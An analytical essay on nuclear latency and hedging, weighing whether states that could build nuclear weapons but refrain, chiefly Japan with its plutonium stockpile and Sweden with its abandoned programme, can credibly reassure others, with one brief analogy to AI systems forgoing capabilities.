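# Nuclear renunciation and latent capability: whether restraint that keeps options open can reassure others

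## Being able to build nuclear weapons and not building them

Ten states have built nuclear weapons since 1945. About three times as many have at some point had plants that make the material for one, and most of those never built a weapon. Political scientists say a state has nuclear latency when it has the materials, plants and skills to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. Latency poses a puzzle for other states because restraint is a real choice only for a country that has the means to build a weapon, and the same means would let it reverse that choice quickly, in some cases within months.

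In 2004, Mohamed ElBaradei was head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. He warned the world's governments that, on some estimates, 40 countries or more knew how to make nuclear weapons. If they also had the material, he said, everyone else was "relying primarily on the continued good intentions of these countries", and those intentions depended on how secure each country felt and could change fast. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, found that many people who repeated the warning left out the condition about material. Greenpeace, for instance, announced in 2005 that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months. The condition is important because the material is the hardest part to obtain.

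### Fissile material and the plants that make it

The fissile material used in nuclear weapons is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Two industrial processes produce it, and both have civilian uses.

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. An enrichment plant, typically a hall of gas centrifuges, raises that share. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, uses the standard definition of low-enriched uranium as less than 20 per cent uranium-235, and most power reactors run on fuel well below that level. A plant that makes reactor fuel can in principle also make weapon material.

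Reprocessing takes used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium that formed in it. There is a civilian case for this too, because today's reactors use only about 5 per cent of the energy potential of their fuel, according to a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper on nuclear recycling, and reprocessing recovers most of the rest for use in new fuel. Only a few countries have pursued it.

Once a state has fissile material, the remaining work is weaponization, which means designing a device, building it and usually testing it. Weaponization has little civilian use, so if others discover it, a government will find it much harder to explain away than enrichment or reprocessing.

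The explanation may well be true. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and an American law will ban imports of its enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment plants as protection against a break in supply. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) casts doubt on energy as a motive. In its statistical analysis of the states that have had such plants, alliances, lasting rivalries and economic strength were associated with acquiring them, while energy consumption and access to energy markets generally were not. The analysis predates the present worry over Russian fuel, and a pattern across some thirty states cannot show what any one government wants, but it does give neighbours a reason to question that government's motives.

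It is hard to estimate how much the plants shorten the time a state needs to build a weapon. In 1977 a team under the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter sorted the states without nuclear weapons into three groups. Nine of them, including Japan, West Germany and Sweden, had full access to fissile material and could have a weapon within a year. Fifteen had a reactor but no separated material and would need four years. Everyone else would need at least six. Sagan thinks the study prescient, but he points out that the team worked from American experience and assumed that governments would face no serious political obstacles at home or abroad. He doubts that any general measure of latency is possible, since two states at the same technical level may need quite different amounts of time to build a weapon.

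Breakout time is how long a state needs, after deciding to build nuclear weapons, to obtain enough fissile material for one. Wohlstetter's figures also include the time needed to build that first weapon. Time to respond is the part of breakout time left after other states have detected the attempt and decided to act, and it may be zero.

### A condition, a policy, a decision and an act

Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, told a workshop in 2024 that latency was real but a "somewhat slippery" concept. It is slippery partly because people use the word for several things. In the strict sense, latency is the condition of being able to build nuclear weapons without having built them. A state can reach it unintentionally, because a continuing civilian nuclear programme makes a bomb easier to build each year.

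Hedging is a policy of deliberately keeping the path to a nuclear weapon open, or shortening it, without deciding to build one. Much of the later work starts from Ariel Levite's 2002 paper *Never Say Never Again*, which defines hedging as "a national strategy of maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain ..." for getting nuclear weapons fairly quickly. Under this definition, the country must be able to produce the weapons with its own technical capacity, within a period ranging from several weeks to a few years.

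A 2014 article, *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, defines hedging as "nuclear latency with intent". This differs from Levite's definition when a government does not want to keep a weapons option but is content for its rivals to believe that it does. Levite's definition would class that government as hedging, because it appears to maintain the option, while the 2014 definition would class it as merely latent. Outsiders see only the appearance, so they would have trouble telling which definition fits. Vipin Narang's view in *Seeking the Bomb* is closer to the 2014 article's, since his hedgers prepare so that they can weaponize later if they need to, and choose to stop short. Neither Levite's definition nor the 2014 one easily fits a government that has not made up its mind. Sagan adopts the term "nuclear ambivalence" for leaderships that are undecided or internally divided, and thinks scholars too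 readily assume that a government seeking an option has already decided on the bomb.

Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president of Iran, came close to stating a hedging policy in 2005. He told the American analyst George Perkovich that as long as Iran could enrich uranium and master the fuel cycle, it needed nothing else, and its neighbours would "draw the proper conclusions". Governments seldom speak this openly, so observers have to infer the policy. *Iran's Nuclear Programme* proposes combining three kinds of evidence: the technical record, the story a government tells its own public, and its diplomacy. But Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence estimates and later studies often ascribed an intention to build weapons to states that had little or none.

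A state renounces nuclear weapons by declaring that it will not have them. The declaration does not settle what happens to its nuclear plants, so a state may renounce weapons and hedge at the same time. Dismantlement means taking apart finished weapons and the facilities that made them. South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them in the 1990s. By Sagan's account, in 2002 it still had between 450 and 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under international inspection. Dismantling the arsenal had therefore left a good part of the country's latent capability in place.

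### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows

Most states renounce nuclear weapons by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire one. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from the states that have it, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

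The treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing. It was long unclear whether it confers a specific right to enrich, though Whitlark and Mehta note that some commentators think the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran established one. IAEA safeguards are meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material from civilian use. A state reports its material, and inspectors compare its accounts with what they find. Safeguards do not cover a government's plans, so a country with a complete set of plants and accurate accounts is in good standing. Inspectors can also miss what a state never reports, as they did for years in Iran.

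Levite thinks these rules encouraged some states to switch from developing weapons to hedging. Wohlstetter's team had already warned in 1977 of states "nearing the bomb without breaking promises not to make it". The political scientist George Quester described one way to do this. A government could let plutonium accumulate and put off all design work, so that it could honestly deny working on a bomb. But Sagan thinks critics of the treaty have overstated the damage. He wrote in 2010 that, for all its flaws, the treaty had not produced a world in which dozens of unarmed states could quickly and easily arm themselves.

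Article X of the treaty also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A government that wanted a weapon could therefore use its declared plants in violation of the treaty, or give notice first and then build. The Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, counts North Korea as the only member to have taken the second course, though Iran has threatened several times to withdraw. North Korea signed in 1985, threatened to leave in 1993, left in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The IAEA had found that it took plutonium-bearing fuel out of its reactor as early as 1989. Other governments therefore had many years of warning, and the three months in Article X added little.

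### How many states have stopped short

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach 2015) counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, ten of which went on to acquire arsenals. The list includes any country that had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, even a single laboratory-scale one, so it mixes states that could arm quickly with states that could barely begin. It is still much better than older counts, which relied on indirect measures such as steel output, car factories and years of running a research reactor. Sagan points out that one of those older scales placed Trinidad and Tobago closer to a nuclear weapon in 2001 than North Korea, which first tested one five years later.

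Whitlark and Mehta count 32 past and present latent states. Five of them (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had a weapons programme. Seventeen had one at some point but never acquired nuclear weapons. The other ten are the nine states that had nuclear weapons in 2019, when Whitlark and Mehta wrote, and South Africa, which once had them. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of latency and international cooperation, gives a figure of thirteen states that have or once had nuclear weapons, presumably by adding Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up.

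By these numbers, more states have started a weapons programme without finishing it than have finished one. Some of the seventeen changed their minds, while others, like Iraq, had their facilities bombed. If Levite is right about the bias in the estimates, a few may never have had much of a programme to abandon. Sagan's 2011 review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, also stresses how uncertain the data are on which states started programmes and which gave them up. Levite gives most of the credit for the small number of armed states to the United States, which he thinks created a political climate that encouraged others to hold back. He adds that some of those states may still abandon restraint if circumstances change.

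### Assurance and the commitment problem

Assurance means grounds for others to believe that restraint will continue. A sincere statement does not provide such grounds, because a government planning a weapon would say the same thing. The grounds might be something others can inspect, such as safeguards accounts or a closed plant, or they might lie in a state's circumstances. A state with a security guarantee (an ally's promise to defend it, sometimes with the ally's nuclear weapons) has less need of a bomb, and others can see this. Whitlark and Mehta expect latent states to have trouble providing assurance. In a tense region, even a government that is not hedging may find it hard to show this, and foreign intelligence on such programmes is often limited.

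The commitment problem would persist even if governments knew each other's intentions. A bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself now to keep it. Suppose a latent state sincerely offers to stay unarmed if its rival pulls troops back from the border, and the rival knows the offer is sincere. Both also know that the latent state could build a weapon some years later and then demand much more than the troop withdrawal. Nothing its government says today removes that possibility. The rival may therefore refuse, or attack while it still has the advantage, even though both sides would have been better off with the settlement. In formal models of the problem, much depends on how large the shift in power is and how quickly it comes.

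There are four main views of what a state's restraint is worth to others when it could build nuclear weapons but doesn't. One is that the restraint is a hedge, as in Japan, where the means to build them remain intact. Another is that a hedge can turn into real renunciation, as in Sweden. A third is that allies hold the restraint in place, as in West Germany. The fourth, latent deterrence, is that the unused capability can itself discourage attack and reassure others. These views differ on whether others would have time to respond if the state changed course, and on whether a state can give up the option itself. A similar question arises with a forgone capability, which is something an AI system could do or soon learn to do, but which the system or its developer declines to use, acquire or keep. If the system could quickly regain the capability, what does forgoing it show others?

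## Japan and the view that restraint with the means intact is a hedge

Japan is the standard example of a country that could build nuclear weapons and has chosen not to. It is the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, and its governments have long campaigned for disarmament. It also has a larger programme for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel than any other state without nuclear weapons. People who think Japan is hedging give more weight to the plutonium than to the campaigning.

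Those who see Japan's restraint as a hedge argue that its reprocessing plants are a better guide to what it could do in ten years than the views of the present cabinet. A plant can take decades to build, while a government can change its policy in an afternoon or be replaced at an election. On this view, a state that renounces nuclear weapons but keeps the plants has shown its neighbours only what it intends now.

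This is the commitment problem, and it would arise even if every minister in Tokyo sincerely opposed the bomb, because a later government could undo any of their promises. Parliament can amend a domestic law, a cabinet can revise a policy, and any government can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On this view, only the loss of the plants would bind a later government, because it would then be years away from a weapon even if it wanted one.

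The claim that Japan's restraint could end quickly is easily confused with the claim that Japan is hedging, which means keeping its plants so that it could end that restraint quickly. The second claim is much harder to establish.

### How Japan renounced the bomb and kept the plants

In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese tuna boat, the Daigo Fukuryu Maru. By early 1955 about 32 million of Japan's 88 million people had signed a petition to ban nuclear weapons, according to Albessard's *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a paper for the French institute Ifri. The Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955 limited nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. Article 2, which Verma and Dasgupta (2025) quote, also requires democratic management and publication of the results, so a secret weapons project would break the law in more than one way.

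The United States kept nuclear weapons nearby, on Okinawa from 1954 to 1972 and on two smaller islands until 1968, while it still administered them. This let the Japanese government rely on American weapons without admitting them to territory it controlled.

China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Three months later Prime Minister Eisaku Sato got President Lyndon Johnson to renew the American promise of nuclear protection, but told him that he could not report it at home because hostility to nuclear weapons was too strong there. In December 1967 Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into its territory. Protests against visits by American warships that might be carrying such weapons were a major reason for his decision.

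A month later Sato presented the principles as one of four pillars of nuclear policy, alongside disarmament, American nuclear protection and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Albessard thinks he did this to keep the principles from overshadowing the American guarantee. Parliament adopted them in 1971 as "national policy", which gives them great moral weight but no legal force. Governments of the Liberal Democratic Party, which has ruled Japan for most of the time since, have consistently refused to write them into law. The renunciation and the civilian nuclear programme have thus been parts of the same policy since 1968, and the renunciation is the part that a cabinet could change without new legislation.

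While Sato was making these promises, officials were also studying whether Japan should have its own bomb, in 1968 and 1970, and they did so again in 1995. The studies became public in the 1990s and attracted suspicion, partly because prime ministers from Nobusuke Kishi in the 1950s to Shinzo Abe had claimed that Japan had the ability to build one. None of the studies recommended a weapons programme, and each concluded that the costs and constraints would outweigh the benefits.

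Albessard argues that the constraints behind this refusal still hold. A Japanese bomb could damage the alliance with the United States and bring sanctions and diplomatic isolation. The public opposes it, and so would some of the people the programme would need. Japan would also face a dangerous interval before the weapons were ready. He finds it inconceivable that China, North Korea or Russia would fail to notice the work or to retaliate, so the attempt would leave Japan less secure.

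The studies are better evidence that Japan's restraint is stable than that it is a hedge, though a government that rejected the bomb on principle would have had little need to ask. A refusal that comes out the same way in 1968, 1970 and 1995 rests on circumstances, which change more slowly than cabinets do. It would also be open to revision if the drawbacks of building a bomb shrank, and one of them, harm to the alliance, might. Some American strategists now argue that nuclear weapons in the hands of allies would serve American interests, because allies would carry more of the burden or because the United States could no longer deter China alone. Albessard says this is a minority view in Washington, but if it became policy, harm to the alliance would no longer be a reason for Japan to refuse.

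Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976. Before joining, it wanted to be sure that the treaty was compatible with American nuclear protection and took account of the security of states without nuclear weapons. In the same years, the oil crises gave it a reason to expand nuclear power. It planned a closed fuel cycle, in which a plant would reprocess used fuel to recover plutonium for use in reactors.

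Japan needed American permission to reprocess because its reactors and fuel came from the United States or used American technology. The agreement between the two countries gives that permission in advance and in general terms. According to Acton's *A Realistic Approach to Solving Japan's Plutonium Problem* (2015), the only other non-nuclear states with such an arrangement at the time were the members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The agreement's first term of thirty years ran to July 2018. After that it would continue if neither side acted, although one provision would in theory let Washington end it without consultation. Any hedge Japan has therefore exists with the consent of an ally, and if Japan used the plutonium for a bomb, it would break its word to the country it relies on for protection.

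### The plutonium, and how long a weapon would take

Acton reports that by 2015, plants had separated about 47 tonnes of plutonium from Japanese fuel. Roughly three-quarters of it was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed the fuel under contract, and around 12 tonnes were in Japan. A weapon needs less than ten kilograms, so the plutonium in Japan was enough, in theory, for more than a thousand weapons.

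The plant that would add to this stockpile is at Rokkasho, in northern Japan. At full capacity it could separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. By 2013 it had cost about 22 billion dollars and was twenty years behind schedule, and by 2015 it had barely operated. In July 2026, Albessard still listed the lack of a fully working closed fuel cycle among the technical obstacles to a Japanese bomb.

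Japan is an odd case for the idea of breakout time because it already has the plutonium. If it were willing to remove that plutonium from international inspection, its breakout time would be close to zero, whether or not Rokkasho ever works. Almost all the delay would come afterwards, in turning the material into a weapon.

Estimates of that delay vary widely because people are timing different things. The Wohlstetter team estimated that Japan could build a first device within a year, assuming no political obstacles. Writers who call Japan a "threshold state" make a similar assumption when they infer a short path from its advanced industry. Albessard points out that Japan has not fully mastered some of the technologies it would need, including detonation, metallurgy and making a warhead small enough to deliver. Mastering these would add time, as would legal constraints, the reluctance of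 the people who would have to do the work, and the wish for more than one weapon. One crude device would do little to deter China, which could destroy it or respond to it, so the more useful estimate for Japan's planners is the time needed to build a small force that could survive an attack. That must be much longer than the time to a first explosion, though nobody can say how long with much confidence.

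Delivering a nuclear weapon may be easier for Japan than building one. Albessard (2022) notes in *Japan's Nuclear Latency* that observers who suspect Japan of hedging often cite its space programme alongside its plutonium, since a country that launches satellites has much of the knowledge needed for long-range missiles.

An outsider would see the same things in Japan whether the government was following the hedging strategy that George Quester described or had no interest in a bomb, so the gaps in its weapons technology do not show which is true. A state that wanted a short path to the bomb could have worked on detonation in the past half-century, and a Carnegie Endowment study of Japan and South Korea concludes that neither has taken the preliminary steps that would turn latency into active hedging. But a careful hedger would also avoid work on detonation, because it has almost no civilian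 explanation, whereas plutonium has one.

### Why the stockpile exists

Japan's reasons for the programme might show whether it is a hedge if the technical record cannot. Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, rejects the idea that Japan deliberately accumulated plutonium and blames domestic politics for the build-up.

Japan first planned to use the plutonium in fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume and would have reduced its dependence on imported fuel. Breeders progressed much more slowly than expected, so Japan turned to burning plutonium mixed with uranium in ordinary reactors, although this was uneconomic. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, nearly all its reactors shut down, and by September 2015 only one was running, which left Japan with almost no way to use the plutonium.

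Closing Rokkasho would have been the obvious response, and the government of Yoshihiko Noda seriously considered it in 2012. Aomori prefecture, which held about 3,000 tonnes of used fuel awaiting reprocessing, objected. The authorities had promised that if reprocessing ended, all of that fuel would go elsewhere, but no other place was ready to take it. The governor threatened to close the prefecture's ports to nuclear waste returning from Britain and France, which would have caused a diplomatic incident with both. Noda's government backed down. The law also barred the electricity companies from spending the money set aside for used fuel on burying it without reprocessing.

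The best evidence against a deliberate hedge is that the government came close to shutting the plant. A government that valued it as a route to the bomb would not have done so, and the pressure that saved the plant came from a prefecture that did not want to be left with the waste. One episode cannot show what every ministry wanted, and some officials may have been glad of the option for reasons they did not state, but the decision to keep the plant makes sense without those reasons.

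Albessard's view seems to have shifted. In 2022 he concluded that Japan's latency was "cultivated" as a diplomatic lever, with the implied threat of rapid armament meant to make China and North Korea less aggressive and to push Washington into stronger guarantees. He cited Abe's claim that the constitution does not forbid nuclear weapons for defence, and calls for a hedging strategy from members of Abe's circle. In 2026 he still thinks such statements may be signals to adversaries and to Washington, but he warns against reading too much into them and writes that it "remains impossible to prove" a coordinated strategy at the highest levels. The two positions are compatible, since politicians can exploit an option that nobody planned. The 2026 position is safer because the statements show only that some leaders saw a use for suspicion that Japan might arm.

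Japan's motive matters less to its neighbours than Acton's account might suggest, because a future government could use the plutonium whatever the reason for having it. In one respect, keeping a plant through inertia is worse than keeping it deliberately. A government that holds a plant as a bargaining chip can trade it away, but the Noda government could not give up Rokkasho even when it was inclined to, so it could not offer the closure as a sign of good faith.

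Japan can offer others inspection, and Acton calls its commitment to international safeguards exemplary. If someone diverted plutonium from a declared plant, inspectors would have a good chance of finding out. Japan has also promised not to separate plutonium for which it has no use, but Acton noticed that the promise sets no limit on the time between separation and use. Plutonium meant for a reactor in twenty or thirty years does not count as excess, so Japan could add to its stockpile for decades without breaking the pledge.

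Acton's remedies would give other countries something definite to check. Japan would use all newly separated plutonium within a fixed period, perhaps five years. It would run Rokkasho only once the fuel factory was ready, and only as fast as reactors could burn the output. It would also negotiate for Britain and perhaps France to take ownership of the Japanese plutonium they hold, which Britain had already offered to do. Japan would still have the plant and the engineers, and so the option of building weapons, but it would have less plutonium at hand, and a growing stockpile would be an early sign that its policy had changed. The host communities, whose resistance defeated Noda, would probably resist a slower schedule too.

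Japan has still not used its capability to build nuclear weapons. It ratified the treaty fifty years ago and has kept to it while the Soviet arsenal expanded, China's grew and North Korea carried out six nuclear tests. A hedge is meant for such times, and Japan has had several occasions to use it. Hughes (2008) judged that the door to a Japanese bomb "remains ajar, even if no one is leading Japan through it", and that description has held for almost two decades.

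However, Japan had American protection throughout the fifty years, so its record is much weaker evidence of how it would behave without a nuclear-armed ally than of how it behaves with one.

### The debate since 2025

Doubts about the United States as an ally have grown since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the nuclear debate in Japan has widened. Most of it concerns the third of Japan's non-nuclear principles, which bans bringing nuclear weapons into the country. Sanae Takaichi argued in a 2024 book that the ban was not "realistic" for a country that relies on American nuclear protection. In November 2025, as prime minister, she declined to confirm that all three principles would remain after a review of the national security strategy, and survivors of the atomic bombings protested.

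In December 2025 an official who advises Prime Minister Takaichi told reporters that Japan should possess nuclear weapons, and opposition parties called for his resignation. In a Jiji Press poll in January 2026, 62.6 per cent of respondents disagreed with him and 16.7 per cent agreed, according to the agency's *60 Pct in Japan Oppose Possessing Nuclear Weapons*. Even among supporters of Takaichi's cabinet, 57.6 per cent disagreed. Jiji Press approached 2,000 people, and 58.5 per cent gave valid answers.

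If Japan allowed American submarines with nuclear weapons to visit its ports, the weapons would stay under American control, and Japan would use none of its own plutonium or skills. An internal Liberal Democratic Party report proposed "2.5" principles along these lines in 2011. Albessard thinks the debate mostly reflects a wish to strengthen the alliance, with little temptation to build a bomb. The question of port visits may soon become practical, because the United States plans to put nuclear cruise missiles on its attack submarines by 2034.

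Some politicians want to go further than port visits and have American nuclear weapons stationed permanently in Japan, with Japan taking part in decisions about their use. The government officially rejects this arrangement, known as nuclear sharing.

Japan may not need to change its non-nuclear principles formally to allow port visits by nuclear-armed ships. In 2010 the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, said that in an emergency "the government of the time would make a decision with its fate at stake". Takaichi's cabinet has reaffirmed this. Those who see Japan's restraint as a hedge can fairly quote Okada, because he admitted that a non-nuclear principle holds only until a government decides otherwise. But his statement applies to the third principle, which bars nuclear weapons from entering Japan, and nobody in office has said the same of the ban on making or owning them.

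Public support for the principles is strong but depends on the question. In December 2025, Jiji Press asked specifically about the third principle, which bans the introduction of nuclear weapons, and 46.6 per cent wanted to keep it while 28.2 per cent wanted a review. The Straits Times' *76% in Japan support upholding 3 non-nuclear principles* reported that in a survey of June and July 2026, 76 per cent wanted to uphold all three principles and 77 per cent opposed nuclear sharing. People seem readier to reconsider the ban on introduction when asked about it separately.

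The US-Asia Law Institute's *Japan's Nuclear Arms Dilemma* describes an experiment that tested whether alarming news would change public opinion. Participants read a randomly assigned short article before answering questions, and some of the articles stressed nuclear threats or cast doubt on the American alliance. Nearly 70 per cent of respondents remained opposed to a Japanese bomb, and those who had read about a weakening alliance still strongly supported disarmament. This shows that opinion is not fragile, but reading an article is milder than losing an ally, so the experiment leaves open how opinion would hold up in a crisis.

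None of this reassures China's government, which has repeatedly accused Japan of remilitarising and of seeking nuclear weapons. On 17 July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said in an online broadcast that Japan could not avoid discussing nuclear weapons and should consider all policies "without taboos". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that Japan's leaders no longer hid their ambition to end the three principles, and a defence ministry spokesman said that breaking away from them seriously violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Poll shows 76% in Japan support upholding Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

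The legal charge is weak because the non-nuclear principles are Japanese policy, not part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a minister's call for discussion does not amount to acquiring a weapon. It is hard to know how much of China's alarm is sincere, since Beijing has reasons to embarrass Tokyo whatever it privately believes. But Chinese officials can cite Japanese ministers' statements and Japan's plutonium to support the accusation, and Japan cannot quickly refute it.

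The best evidence on how durable the restraint is comes from a survey of "strategic elites" in Japan and South Korea, led by Victor Cha and Kristi Govella for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The respondents were current and former officials, members of parliament, academics, think-tank experts and company executives. The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of those in Japan and 75 per cent in South Korea either opposed a national bomb or were unsure. The Japanese respondents who favoured one were most concerned about a lack of long-term American commitment.

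The figure of 80 per cent combines convinced opponents with undecided people. Govella (*Behind the Headlines*, September 2026) says a majority are opposed, so firm opposition is somewhere between 50 and 80 per cent. Cha and Govella finished collecting answers at the end of October 2025, before Takaichi declined to confirm the principles and before her adviser's remark.

The respondents' views were conditional, and support in Japan could rise quickly if South Korea acquired nuclear weapons. CSIS experts said this might have a larger effect than a cut in American troops in the region. Albessard cites the finding but doubts that a South Korean bomb would be the main trigger for a Japanese one. He argues that China and North Korea both armed without provoking Japan to follow, so it would be strange if a friendly democracy did. His argument is good as far as the threat goes. But a South Korean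 bomb, unlike the Chinese and North Korean tests, would give many people in Tokyo a reason to doubt the American guarantee. South Korea relies on the same guarantee, and they would conclude that Seoul had stopped believing in it.

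## Sweden and the view that a hedge can turn into renunciation

Sweden spent more than twenty years preparing to build nuclear weapons, then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and let the preparations lapse. People who draw a hopeful lesson from this argue that a government that stops paying to maintain its ability to build weapons loses a little of that ability every year, whatever its ministers privately want. Laboratories need staff and money, reactors wear out, and people who know how to handle plutonium retire.

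Meanwhile, people acquire reasons to leave things as they are. The armed forces spend the money on aircraft, weapons scientists take up other work, and diplomats build careers on opposing nuclear weapons. After a generation, much of the public also sees the country as an opponent of nuclear weapons. A later government that wanted a bomb would have to rebuild the plants and win over or defeat all these people. The argument does not depend on whether Sweden was sincere in 1968, because a hedge that nobody maintains becomes a renunciation whatever the government intended. Japan is not a counterexample, because it has kept its plants, and the people of Aomori have reasons to keep them too.

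### The Swedish programme and "freedom of action"

Most of what is publicly known about the programme comes from Thomas Jonter, who studied the declassified archives of the Swedish National Defence Research Institute (FOA). *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001) traces the programme's start to 17 August 1945, eleven days after Hiroshima, when the representative of Sweden's Supreme Commander asked FOA what it knew about the atomic bomb. FOA's main task was to find out how Sweden could protect itself, but from the outset it also looked into making a bomb.

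In 1947 the state set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop nuclear power. Two years later the company and FOA divided the work, with FOA doing the weapons research and the company building reactors and a reprocessing plant. They chose reactors that run on natural uranium and use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow the neutrons. Such a reactor can produce both electricity and plutonium. Sweden had its own low-grade uranium, so it would not need enriched fuel from a supplier who could forbid military use. Torsten Magnusson, FOA's head of physics, saw another advantage in a 1955 study, which was that if Sweden decided against the bomb, the power programme could still use most of what had been paid for and built, and even the plutonium.

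The public debate became serious in 1954, when the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, openly argued for Swedish nuclear weapons. He wanted them mainly for use against an invasion, and FOA planned an arsenal of about a hundred tactical weapons. Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first favoured them, but his party was split. In 1956 he persuaded its board to put off a decision until 1958.

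By then FOA had prepared two research programmes. The "device programme" would produce a prototype weapon by 1966, and the "protection programme" would study how to defend the country against other states' weapons. The second was not much smaller, as FOA estimated that it would need 283 people and 100 million kronor, compared with 395 people and about 120 million for the first. Parliament chose the protection programme in July 1958, but it did not renounce the bomb. Under a policy called "freedom of action", which was hedging by Levite's definition, Sweden would wait to see how the world developed and do research so that it would have lost little time if it later decided to build.

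The policy required separating research on protection from research on design, which was hard because planning defences against a weapon requires knowing how it works. The 1958 bill ruled out only work aimed directly at designing weapons. In 1960 the government also forbade FOA to do research aimed at producing the technical and economic information needed to manufacture or test them. At FOA's request, AB Atomenergi completed detailed studies of a Swedish plutonium factory that year, including its costs and staffing. From 1962 the government left the ban out of its instructions.

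Whether FOA broke the rules is disputed. In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson alleged that a small circle had deceived parliament, and that by 1965 Sweden was six months from a bomb. Olof Forssberg, a defence ministry lawyer, replied in a 1987 official report that FOA had always stayed within its limits. Jonter thinks Larsson exaggerated, but he concludes that FOA overstepped them on a few occasions between 1958 and 1962 and that the defence minister must have known. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, more bluntly describes protection research as in practice a cover for continued technical preparations. A foreign government that relied on the distinction in 1960 would have been misled about what Sweden was doing.

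Jonter judges that by the mid-1960s Sweden could probably have produced a first device within two years, but the military estimated in 1965 that getting from a decision to production would take five and a half years. Sweden still had no reprocessing plant and too little heavy water that was free of foreign inspection. No government had ever decided to build a weapon, so by Jonter's strict definition Sweden had an advanced latent capability but never a weapons programme.

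### Why Sweden stopped

A 1962 estimate by a military study group suggested that Sweden could afford nuclear weapons. A hundred of them, with the aircraft, missiles or submarines to carry them, would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, or about 5 per cent of the defence budget over ten years. The group thought this would do little harm to other weapons programmes. The armed services were less sure. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear money to go to the air force, and the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft. By 1965 the Supreme Commander was calling the bomb a political matter and asking only for research money.

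Political support for the bomb had also fallen. Inga Thorsson, who led the Social Democratic women's federation, campaigned against the bomb from inside the governing party, and churches, unions and peace groups joined in. Between 1957 and 1965, the share of Swedes who favoured a Swedish bomb fell from 40 to 17 per cent, and the share who opposed it rose from 36 to 69 per cent. Erlander began to have doubts in 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable.

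West Germany felt American pressure as an ally, while non-aligned Sweden felt it mostly through its suppliers. In 1960 the United States adopted a policy of opposing a Swedish bomb. It was also selling enriched uranium cheaply to buyers who agreed not to use it for weapons. Sweden's planners had intended the Marviken reactor to make plutonium from natural uranium, but the power industry preferred the cheaper American fuel, which came with American inspection. Jan Rydberg, a Swedish chemist, asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the American atomic energy commission, whether the low price was political, and Seaborg denied it. Jonter wrote in 2001 that the price was presumably part of the American policy, and in 2019 he stated this as fact.

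The cheap fuel separated the power programme from the weapons plan. Until then, each new reactor had also brought Sweden closer to a bomb, with little extra political difficulty. From 1965, building a weapon would have required separate military reactors, which parliament would have had to approve openly.

Swedish officers also came to believe that the United States would protect them anyway. An American policy paper of 1960 said that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Johan Wennstrom, writing in the British magazine The Spectator, lists an American promise of a nuclear guarantee among the reasons the plans ended. Jonter, however, found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government of its intention. If he is right, Sweden's case for the bomb weakened partly because its officers believed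 in a guarantee that the United States had not given.

The military had already proposed stockpiling heavy water and uranium, and in late 1965 it asked for design work that would shorten the time needed to build a weapon. The government refused in its 1966 budget, and Jonter regards this as the practical end of the plans. Parliament agreed in 1968 that a bomb was not in Sweden's interest. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that August and ratified it in January 1970. The budget had already settled the outcome, but the treaty made the plans much harder to revive.

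### How the option ran down

Much of the decay consisted of facilities that Sweden never built. AB Atomenergi bought land on the west coast for a reprocessing plant but dropped the plan. A proposed heavy-water factory at Ljungaverk was never built, the uranium works at Ranstad never became the large producer its planners intended, and Marviken never went into operation. The Ågesta reactor near Stockholm, which planners once thought could yield enough plutonium for two weapons a year, closed in 1974.

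FOA dismantled its work quickly. It turned its nuclear chemistry department over to materials research in 1970, and by 1972 it had shut and decontaminated its plutonium laboratory. All its research had by then used only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium, while one weapon of the type it studied would have needed about six. In 1986 the last two grams of plutonium went to Uppsala University. The uranium went to the research centre at Studsvik, and staff poured seven kilograms of heavy water down the drain.

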